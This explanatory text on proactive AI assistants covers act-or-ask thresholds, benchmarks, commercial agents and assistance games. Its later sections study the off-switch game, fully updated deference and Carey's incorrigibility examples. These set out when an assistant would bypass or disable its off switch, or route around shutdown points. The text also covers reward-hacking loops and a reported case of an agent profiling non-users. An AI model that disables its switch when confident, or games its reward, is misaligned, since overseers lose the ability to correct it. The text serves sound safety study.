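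The gains also went mostly to users who wanted more help. The score rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible, but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck. Coco seems to have learned to speak up when it had been too quiet more than it learned to hold back.

F1 can't show whether this was a good trade, because it counts an unwanted offer and a missed chance as equally bad. Suppose two assistants each make ten useful offers. The first one's only mistakes are ten unwanted offers, and the second one's are ten missed chances. Both score 0.67, but with the coffee values, the first is worth 40 − 60 = −20 and the second is worth 40 − 20 = 20. Coco's score rose during the week-long trial, which shows that its timing came to match people's reactions better, but whether they were better off depends on how much each unwanted offer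 bothered them.

### Proposing before acting

A designer can require the assistant to get permission every time, instead of estimating when it is safe to act. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant and a simulated phone to test it on. In one of their examples, a user with a half-finished shopping list gets a message from a roommate saying they are out of soap. A proactive assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

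The assistant has separate modes for observing and executing. While observing, it can read information in any app but can't change anything. At each turn it either waits or sends the user a proposal. If the user accepts, a second part of the assistant gets full access to the apps and carries out the task. If the user refuses, the assistant goes back to observing.

A language model simulated the user and had to open apps and move between screens as a person would. It received only the shortened notifications that a phone displays, whereas the assistant could read whole messages. The benchmark had 143 tasks involving communication, scheduling and other everyday activities, and each run lasted at most ten turns. The researchers ran every task four times with each of seven language models as the assistant. Five of these models show the range of results.

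| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the completion rates are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. Claude and Gemini completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini made proposals on about 50% more turns. Completion rates alone would not show this difference, which a real user would notice every day.

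An assistant can also fail at a task after the user accepts its proposal. The simulated user accepted most of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen completed less than a fifth of the tasks. The threshold should account for the risk of failure. If half of the assistant's attempts fail when the user wants coffee, and a failure is as bad as a missed chance, the average value of those attempts falls from 4 to 1, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 6/9 = 0.67.

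Many of the weaker proposals came too early. The assistant might read a complete email and offer to schedule a meeting when the user had seen only the first line of the notification. The user often ignored the offer and read the email first. This happened with 75% of Gemma's proposals and 18% of Claude's. LookOut's users had also wanted time to read before scheduling anything, which suggests that an assistant should keep track of what the user has seen as well as what they need.

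The experiment compared models within one design, so it doesn't show how much the permission step helps. The simulated user was instructed to reject vague proposals and never got tired of reading them. Asking first can also leave the user worse off. By the table of thresholds above, someone who wants coffee 99% of the time would be better off if the assistant made it without asking, even if a mistake would use up the last beans. A strict rule of asking first makes more sense when a mistake would be serious or when the assistant's probabilities are unreliable.

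### Preparing help without interrupting

An assistant can also do work in advance and keep it until the person needs it. A wrong guess then wastes some computing but doesn't interrupt anyone. If this reduces the harm of a mistake from 6 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so preparing for unlikely needs can be worthwhile.

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, a system that decides between a user's messages whether to start work unasked. ProAct predicts what the user may ask next and scores each possible need from 0 to 100 for relevance, how much ProAct still has to find out, how much the work would add to what it has stored, and timeliness. If the four scores average at least 60, ProAct looks for information and writes a short note. In one example, the user has just scheduled a project review, and slides for the review score 95, 80, 90 and 95. The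 average is 90, so ProAct starts on them.

After ProAct prepares a result, it can show it to the user immediately, save it for a later reply, or store it silently in case the user asks. Only the first option interrupts the user, so ProAct reserves it for results whose expected benefit outweighs the interruption.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios, each with a sheet of facts and a list of needs that a simulated user raised in order. Some needs followed from others. For example, a new employee who learns how much their employer contributes to their pension is likely to ask how to enrol. The simulated user skipped any need that ProAct had already covered.

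The researchers compared ProAct with an assistant that only answered questions and with one that searched between messages without predicting anything.

| Assistant | Turns to cover all essential needs | Turns with a user question | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 8.11 | 9.14 | 13.2% |
| Searches without predicting | 8.04 | 9.04 | 12.4% |
| ProAct | 6.91 | 8.08 | 9.5% |

Searching without a prediction barely helped, although it used about 70,000 extra tokens (pieces of text) per scenario. ProAct used 112,000 and saved the user about one question per conversation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of computing, which has been falling quickly, and on how much users mind asking.

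More preparation brought diminishing returns. In a test on 50 scenarios, raising the search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions the user had to ask didn't fall steadily, because the extra searches tended to cover less important or more distant needs.

The scenarios probably make ProAct look more useful than it would be in ordinary conversation, because the researchers wrote predictable needs into them. Hu and colleagues describe the results as controlled evidence rather than a guarantee for real assistants, and warn that ProAct can still do harm by pushing low-value material.

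### What Dots and Muse do unasked

Commercial assistants now make these decisions for large numbers of people. OpenAI announced a personal agent, called a dot, in *Introducing dots* in September 2026 and opened it to cheaper subscriptions in December. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works between conversations. According to *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns how they like to work. The user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time.

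A dot can also draw on more than 4,000 apps if the user connects them. When the user isn't working with it, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. Reynar (2026) reports in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that its tools for this background research are read-only. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The dot worked in the same order as Nathani and colleagues' assistant, which observes, proposes and then acts.

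Dots have similar limits in OpenAI's other examples. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts the refund request only once the user approves. Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026) that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Users can write custom rules about what a dot may do, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

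Meta launched its own agent, Muse, earlier the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. Muse can order groceries and call customer service for the user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse asks for access to email, calendars, shopping accounts and health data.

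Muse also collects information about people who have never used it. For TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), journalists reviewed internal instructions under which Muse maps its users and their contacts and shares anonymised insights across its system. A threshold based only on benefit and harm to the user leaves out the harm to these contacts. An assistant that uses such a threshold will read a friend's messages whenever doing so makes its help slightly better.

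An assistant with read-only access can do less damage, but its access to information is not limited. Requiring approval protects users only if they check what they are approving, and Nathani and colleagues note that some people accept proposals without checking. Suppose a person approves one in ten mistaken requests when acting on a mistake means a loss of 54. Nine refusals lose 1 each and the one approval loses 54, so the average loss from an unwanted request rises from 1 to 6.3. This raises the threshold for asking from 0.17 to 0.56. Sending many requests will probably also make careless approvals more common.

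## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

The thresholds for acting and asking treat each decision separately, but what an assistant does now also affects what it will know later. It can ask "Coffee?" and get an answer, or wait to see where the person walks. An assistance game models an assistant that accounts for this by planning several steps ahead.

### The rules of the game

Formally, an assistance game starts when chance draws a state of the world and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both the person and the assistant know. θ stands for whatever makes this person's goals different from someone else's, such as wanting tea, and only the person observes it. At each step, the person takes an action a_H, the assistant takes an action a_R, and the world moves to a new state. The shared reward function is R(*s*, a_H, a_R; θ), and the two players look for a pair of policies that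 maximises the expected total

J(π_H, π_R) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each step. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant doesn't need the whole history to play optimally, because the current state and its probabilities for each θ are enough.

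The kitchen assistant that Fern and colleagues tested in 2006 already had most of these parts. In a fuller account from 2014, Fern and colleagues call their model a hidden-goal decision process. In this model, the user is part of the environment and acts by a fixed rule. Even when every action has a fully predictable outcome, finding the assistant's best plan is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in the worst case. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

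Help is much easier to plan if the user is competent and accepts useful help, and if wrong help does no harm. Fern and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a simple rule that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. If each useful act earns 1 and there are eight equally likely goals, the rule earns on average at most 3 less than that assistant, however long the task is. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the rule can make only a few wrong guesses.

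### Why the person has a reason to teach

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player in a game with the assistant, which gives the person a reason to act differently when the assistant is watching. In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

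Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that expects people to act as if they were alone will then conclude that θ, the value of a paperclip, is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the assistant will conclude that they value both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 on the items the assistant makes.

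Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people demonstrate a task as well as they can. But someone who understands the assistant may teach it more by demonstrating the task slightly badly. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, a teacher who visited every good area of a map taught a robot significantly more than one who went straight to the best area.

Solving such games exactly is slow, because a plan must specify what the person would do for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's behaviour as teaching.

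### Asking, waiting and fetching a mug

Suppose coffee and tea are equally likely and the assistant has time for two actions. Starting the right drink is again worth 4 and starting the wrong one −6. Fetching a mug is worth 1, because both drinks need one. Asking is worth −1, because it interrupts the person, but it gets a clear answer. If the person is about to walk to the grinder or the kettle, the assistant will know the right drink with probability 0.88 after that move. The table shows the expected total for each first action, followed by the best second one.

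| First action | Person about to move | Person sitting still |
|---|---|---|
| Start the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 2.8 | 1 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch a mug | 3.8 | 1 |

When the person is about to move, the assistant should fetch a mug. The person will have moved by the time the mug is on the counter, and starting the more likely drink then has an expected value of 2.8, as calculated earlier. When the person is sitting still, waiting provides no information, so the assistant should ask.

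The reward function contains no bonus for patience or asking questions. Both are worthwhile only because they improve the assistant's next action. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with training a language model on ratings of single responses, which gives it little reason to ask what the user meant, since the benefit usually comes only in a later response.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

A person steering a robot arm with joysticks can benefit from help long before the robot knows what they are reaching for. Many shared-control systems predict the most likely target and help the person reach it, adding more help as their confidence grows. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot help with every possible target at once, weighted by its probability:

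Q(*a*) = Σ P(*g*) Q_g(*a*)

Here Q_g(*a*) is the expected cost of reaching target *g* if the robot makes movement *a* now. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest average cost. If a cup and a canteen are both ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with either. If the hand is directly between them, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot leaves the choice to the user.

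This formula is a shortcut that assumes the robot will know the target by the next moment, so the robot never acts just to find out what the target is. That is reasonable while someone is moving a joystick, because new evidence arrives constantly. In the kitchen, the shortcut would stop the assistant from asking what someone wants when they are sitting still.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the new system and an older one that helped with only the most likely target, picking up a canteen, a block and a cup with each. With the new system, they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks significantly less. But when asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave the new one an average of 4.1 out of 7 and the older one 4.9. When asked to compare the two on a scale from 1 (prefer the older system) to 7 (prefer the new one), they gave an average of 2.9.

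Neither difference in preference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the older system. But it gives a reason to doubt that faster help is always more welcome. Participants felt less in control with the new system, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some users let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it, while others kept pushing against it. A few thought they might like the new system better with practice.

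The robot's cost function included a penalty for departing from the user's commands, but perhaps the penalty was too small. An assistance game has the same weakness. If the reward function leaves out how much people like doing things themselves, the best policy will take over too much.

### Building a house from an unknown plan

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which a user and an assistant build a house in Minecraft from a plan that only the user can see. They build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain a point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point for each change that takes it further away.

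An assistant with a memory, trained using the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, built about 0% of the house. Early in training, most of an assistant's blocks are wrong. If 30% are right, for example, the average reward per block is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant therefore learns to do nothing before it can learn to interpret the user's actions. The reward also depends on what the user does, which makes the effect of the assistant's own actions harder to detect.

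The researchers tried several remedies, including rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward if it stopped the user from building and placed the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. A neural network uses the game's history to predict which block belongs at each location and what the user will do next. It also estimates how well the game is going and suggests actions for the assistant. A search then simulates many continuations, using the predictions to fill in the user's actions and the rewards. If the network predicts an 80% chance that a wall continues, placing the next block has an immediate expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it predicts only a 30% chance of a window, placing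 one has an immediate expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. After each batch of games, the network learns from the real plans, the user's real actions and the search's choices.

The table shows the results for 1,000 games with a simulated user, building houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
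| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO after several remedies | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player, in varying orders. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when a user corrected a mistake by breaking one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero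 removed others that were wrong in the same way.

This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty can help real people, even with an enormous number of possible goals. The comparison with imitation is less certain, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions but only nine sessions of an expert helping someone. More of these expert sessions might have narrowed the gap. The game also suits the method unusually well, because its designers knew exactly how to score a block once they knew the plan, while nobody can write down every θ that a person in a kitchen might have.

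Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a way to extend the method to language models. The assistant would talk to a simulated user whose task it can't see, and a second model that knows the task would judge the result. The assistant could then raise its score by asking questions, but not by fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge.

### How well can two partners learn to cooperate?

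The Minecraft assistant trained in advance with a simulated user, but two partners who start without a shared language have to learn what each other's actions mean as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how quickly they can do this. In each round of their game, the person has a preference and takes an action, and the assistant responds. The assistant sees the action and the resulting reward but never the preference.

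There are too many joint policies to check one by one. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, the person has 5¹⁰ policies and the assistant has 5⁵, which makes about 30 billion pairs. But each of the person's actions triggers one response, so a joint policy amounts to a short menu of responses from which the person picks the best one for today's preference. A new response adds less when the menu already has more good ones, and efficient algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns.

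Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used this to design learning algorithms for both players that reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. The average shortfall from that share shrinks towards zero over the rounds, and does so faster if the players agree on a code beforehand. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

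The 63% is a guarantee for the hardest games, so partners may do much better in an ordinary kitchen. But the guarantee assumes the person also follows the right learning algorithm, which real people won't do exactly. It also assumes the person's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The researchers proved that there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they may when the assistant's suggestions change what someone likes.

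### When one action can settle the goal

Some games let the person reveal the goal with a single action. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order.

Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape will always put their block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. When the person puts a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. This is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person puts theirs on top instead, the probability of the wide shape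 falls to 0. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, even if it assumes that people are perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person considers how it will respond. Someone who wants the tall shape would put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot therefore infers that a person who puts the block at the side wants the wide shape, and it finishes that shape correctly. The researchers proved that this reasoning gives an optimal solution in a single round whenever the person can signal each goal with a different action without penalty. They tested it only on this block example.

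However, people may not be signalling. If they act as if they were alone, half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and this robot will infer the wrong goal. With the same starting probabilities, it would build the right shape 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, compared with 100% if people do signal and 80% for the robot that always ends up building the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their kind of robot is still easier to control when its model of people is wrong, since it responds more strongly to what they do. In this example, a person who wants the tall shape can learn to start on top, whereas the other robot will never build the wide shape, whatever the person does.

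### The off-switch game

A person can also correct an assistant by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant that wants to maximise a person's reward would let the person switch it off. The assistant has a plan but doesn't know its value to the person, *U*. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

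Suppose the assistant thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the assistant lets the person decide, and the person always judges correctly, only good plans go ahead, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it has no rule requiring it to obey and no separate interest in being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

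The assistant has to treat the person's choice as evidence about the plan. If a random fault switched the assistant off 40% of the time, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the assistant would do better to disconnect the switch.

People make mistakes too. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of deferring is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

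This falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4, so an assistant should stop deferring to someone who errs more than 40% of the time. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the plan is good, and *p* is at least a half, deferring is better when 1 − *p* is greater than *e*, meaning that the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

In the Boltzmann model, the person's error rate *e* depends on how much is at stake. With β = 1, a person would misjudge a plan worth 10 or −10 about once in 22,000 times, but would misjudge a plan worth 1 or −1 about 27% of the time. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore act by itself when the stakes are small and let the person decide when they are large.

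For a belief about *U* that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an exact formula for the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

advantage = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets a plan worth *U* go ahead, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good plans from bad. The second term is the value that would be lost to overrides if they were unrelated to the plan's value.

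The formula sometimes implies, correctly, that an assistant should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure that it should keep driving safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it should stop, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers can make an assistant more obedient by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but it will then defer when it should act, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. An overconfident assistant will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the off-switch problem in which the person sends a signal about their preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those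 preferences.

### Does deference fade with confidence?

As an assistant learns more about what a person wants, it has less reason to defer to them. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad plan −10 and a blocked plan 0, and the person misjudges 10% of plans. When the assistant is 60% confident that its plan is good, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

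An assistant might disable the switch even before it becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the plan. If the assistant could instead disable the switch, learn the plan's true value by watching the person for an hour, and then decide, that would be worth 6, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The assistant would therefore disable the switch to keep learning.

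The best reply is that the person should want this if the assistant's beliefs are accurate. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time, the assistant will serve the person better by acting than by deferring. The car's earlier uncertainty about the route is not a reason to let the toddler stop it now.

This reply works only if the 0.95 is accurate. If the plan's real chance of being good is still 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5, but the assistant's calculation will still favour acting. People want an off switch mainly for cases like this, when an assistant is confident but wrong.

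*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes how this question divided Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games, and MIRI, the organisation of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It illustrates MIRI's worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI might well ask people, but no answer about colours would lead it to stop making paperclips.

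Some defenders of assistance games accept the point but think it proves less than critics believe. They argue that an assistant with a good enough model of people would learn the right goals and become confident only when it should, and that uncertainty alone cannot make up for a model that excludes the truth. Critics respond that building such a model is the hardest part of the problem, and that they wanted a way to correct an assistant in case its designers get the model wrong.

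### When the model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how a single programming error can remove a system's reason to accept correction. In Carey's example, a system can choose a safe action worth 1 to everyone, or a risky one worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which kind of person it is helping, but it chooses the risky action either way.

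In 5% of cases, a faulty system deals with someone for whom the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, more than all the other cases combined could raise it. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system compares shutting down, which is worth 0, with 2 or 54. It may learn from the command which kind of person it is dealing with, but it would still judge shutting down to be the worse choice for either kind.

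Carey then considered a system programmed to shut down whenever a person tells it to, whatever it calculates to be best. The person can request the safe action and shut down any system that does something else. Each of the nine working systems in ten then scores 1 and the faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the point where people can shut it down, it will take that route, and the average becomes negative again.

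Rewarding the system for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is large, systems that are working properly shut down too, and nobody gets help. If the reward exactly matches what the system expects to gain by carrying on, the system has no strong reason to avoid the switch or to seek it out. But then even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, makes avoiding it worthwhile.

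Errors in the assistant's model of the person can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant rightly puts the chance that a plan is good at 70%, but assumes that the person errs 40% of the time when the real figure is 5%. It calculates that acting is worth 4 and deferring 3, so it bypasses the switch, even though deferring was actually worth 6.5.

Carey's numbers show that such failures are possible, but they don't measure how common the failures would be. A designer can make them less likely by having the assistant consider a wider range of possible reward functions and estimate its own reliability more cautiously. In the example, the faulty system would have some reason to take a shutdown command seriously if it assigned even a small probability to its reward function having the wrong sign. But no practical system can be uncertain about everything that might matter. Carey therefore argues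 that the ability to shut a system down should depend on one small, carefully checked part of it, and not on the whole reward model being right.

The off-switch game supports using uncertainty for everyday decisions, such as whether to start the coffee or ask first. It gives much weaker support for relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, because the assistant would have to recognise a correction using the same model that produced the mistake. A separate stop command will also sometimes stop an assistant that was right. In a kitchen, that usually just makes the coffee late, but the toddler's car could stop in traffic, so the designer would have to decide who may use the command and how the car can stop safely.

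## Learning subgoals under a fixed goal of satisfying the user

An assistant that takes on a job lasting months, such as keeping coffee in the house, has to know when to stop. The two-layer design deals with this by fixing only the top-level goal, satisfying the user, and learning every subgoal beneath it.

### What a subgoal is worth

The top-level goal refers to whatever the user wants, without specifying coffee, much as "the occupier" on an envelope refers to whoever lives at the address.

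A subgoal has no value of its own. It is worth only its expected contribution to the user's reward under the assistant's current beliefs:

V(subgoal) = Σ P(θ | evidence) × C(subgoal, θ)

Here θ is one set of goals the user might have, as in an assistance game, and C is how much the subgoal would add to the user's total reward if the user had those goals.

Suppose a week's supply of coffee is worth 3 if the user still wants it and −2 if they don't. If the probability that they want it is 0.9, the expected value of buying it is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5. If the user gives up coffee and the probability falls to 0.1, the expected value is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. The expected value is zero at a probability of 0.4, so the assistant should stop buying coffee when the probability is lower than that.

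The assistant can notice the change without being told. Suppose a user who still wants coffee skips it one morning in three, and a user who has given it up skips it every morning. Each morning without coffee then divides the odds that the user still wants it by three.

| Mornings in a row without coffee | Probability they still want it | Value of buying more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
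| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −1.5 |

An assistant that stored only "buy coffee every Friday" can't make this calculation, because it has no record of why it buys coffee. It will keep buying, at a loss of 2 a week, for as long as the order goes through. When a system adopts a means as a permanent goal like this, researchers call it intrinsification.

Subgoals also have subgoals. Buying coffee may require a working payment card, and the assistant may descale the kettle so that the coffee tastes better. If the user switches to tea, the assistant should cancel the coffee order but still descale the kettle, because the user also needs it for tea. The assistant therefore has to store every reason for a subgoal and drop the subgoal only when none of them still holds.

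### Mistaking a means for an end

The assistant can misread why the user made a choice, even before it stores anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

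Marklund and colleagues proved that this error can lead to the worst possible outcome, even though an assistant that rewards steps towards a goal might be expected to reach the goal. Their model has three abstract states, which we can picture as a person being at home, at the airport and with a distant friend. The person is usually at home, with a reward of 0 a day. On one day in a hundred they manage to set off to see the friend. They spend a day at the airport, with a reward of −1, and then a day with the friend, with a reward of 50, before going home. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 49, or 0.48 a day.

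Being at the airport is unpleasant but valuable, because the visit comes next. Starting there instead of at home saves about 100 days of waiting, which gives it a long-run value of about 48. If the assistant's learned reward is 96% true reward and 4% long-run value, the airport's reward rises from −1 to 0.96, while the visit's hardly changes. Under the learned reward, making trips earns 0.50 a day and staying at the airport earns 0.96. An assistant that maximises the learned reward will keep the person at the airport forever, at a true reward of −1 a day.

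This can happen when the thing the person really wants can't happen often and the step before it can go on indefinitely. Potential shaping, described earlier, also changes the rewards of intermediate states, but it is harmless because the changes cancel out over time. Here they don't cancel out, because the extra reward for the airport comes again every day.

The usual way of learning from comparisons can produce this error in full, because people often judge a clip by where it leads, while the method assumes they judge it by the reward within it. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge clips by where they lead, and compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. In the story, the airport would get a reward of about 48 and the visit about 49.5.

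Something similar happened in a 2018 study of Atari games. An agent with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on the way to a key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Hand-written rewards have failed in the same way. In a boat race, an agent's designers rewarded it for hitting targets to encourage it to finish laps, but it went round in circles hitting the same ones.

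For an example closer to an assistant, Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake might repeat it forever, especially since a cured patient would stop coming. A developer who noticed could correct that behaviour, but the system might then start repeating some other step. The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof covers only the three-state model, so we don't know how often this happens in deployed assistants.

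Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had proposed a remedy, which is to give each clip a score with two parts:

score = total reward in the clip + V(final state)

V reflects what the person believes will follow a clip, whether or not they are right. The algorithm estimates the reward and V separately. Clips with the same ending are particularly useful because V cancels out. Suppose two clips of equal length end at the friend's door, but one includes a day at the airport in place of a day at home. If the person picks the clip with the day at home 73% of the time, the reward for a day at the airport must be 1 lower than for a day at home, however much they look forward to the visit.

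Marklund and Van Roy proved that any reward function that fits such choices, together with some V, also ranks whole futures as the person would. Their proof assumes the person imagines every clip continuing in a single consistent way. In simulations, the method recovered the reward even when the simulated person had false beliefs about their surroundings, whereas the regret model from earlier infers rewards correctly only if those beliefs are right. But an assistant in a home can rarely choose which clips people compare, and a small amount of confusion was enough to strand the traveller.

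### Subgoals the user never mentions

An assistant can also miss a subgoal because the user thought it was too obvious to mention. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they want to see. If the assistant sends them by metro, they will reach the museum but miss what they wanted to see on the way.

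Their method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal must pass through. If the user believes something is a bottleneck, they have no reason to ask for it. The assistant doesn't know exactly what the user believes, so it considers a range of possible beliefs and lists the bottlenecks under each. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, it adds a penalty for visiting that state that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still earns a positive reward, it reaches the goal without visiting the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

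The assistant then looks for a plan that passes through as many of the listed states as possible, and asks about the ones it can't include. Suppose the list contains the river, the centre and the port, and the assistant can reach the first two on the way to the museum but not the port. It asks only about the port. If the tourist wants to see the port, the assistant can tell them that no plan will satisfy them. Otherwise, it can take them past the river and the centre without asking whether they care about either. Tulli and colleagues proved that asking about unreachable states first never increases the expected number of questions.

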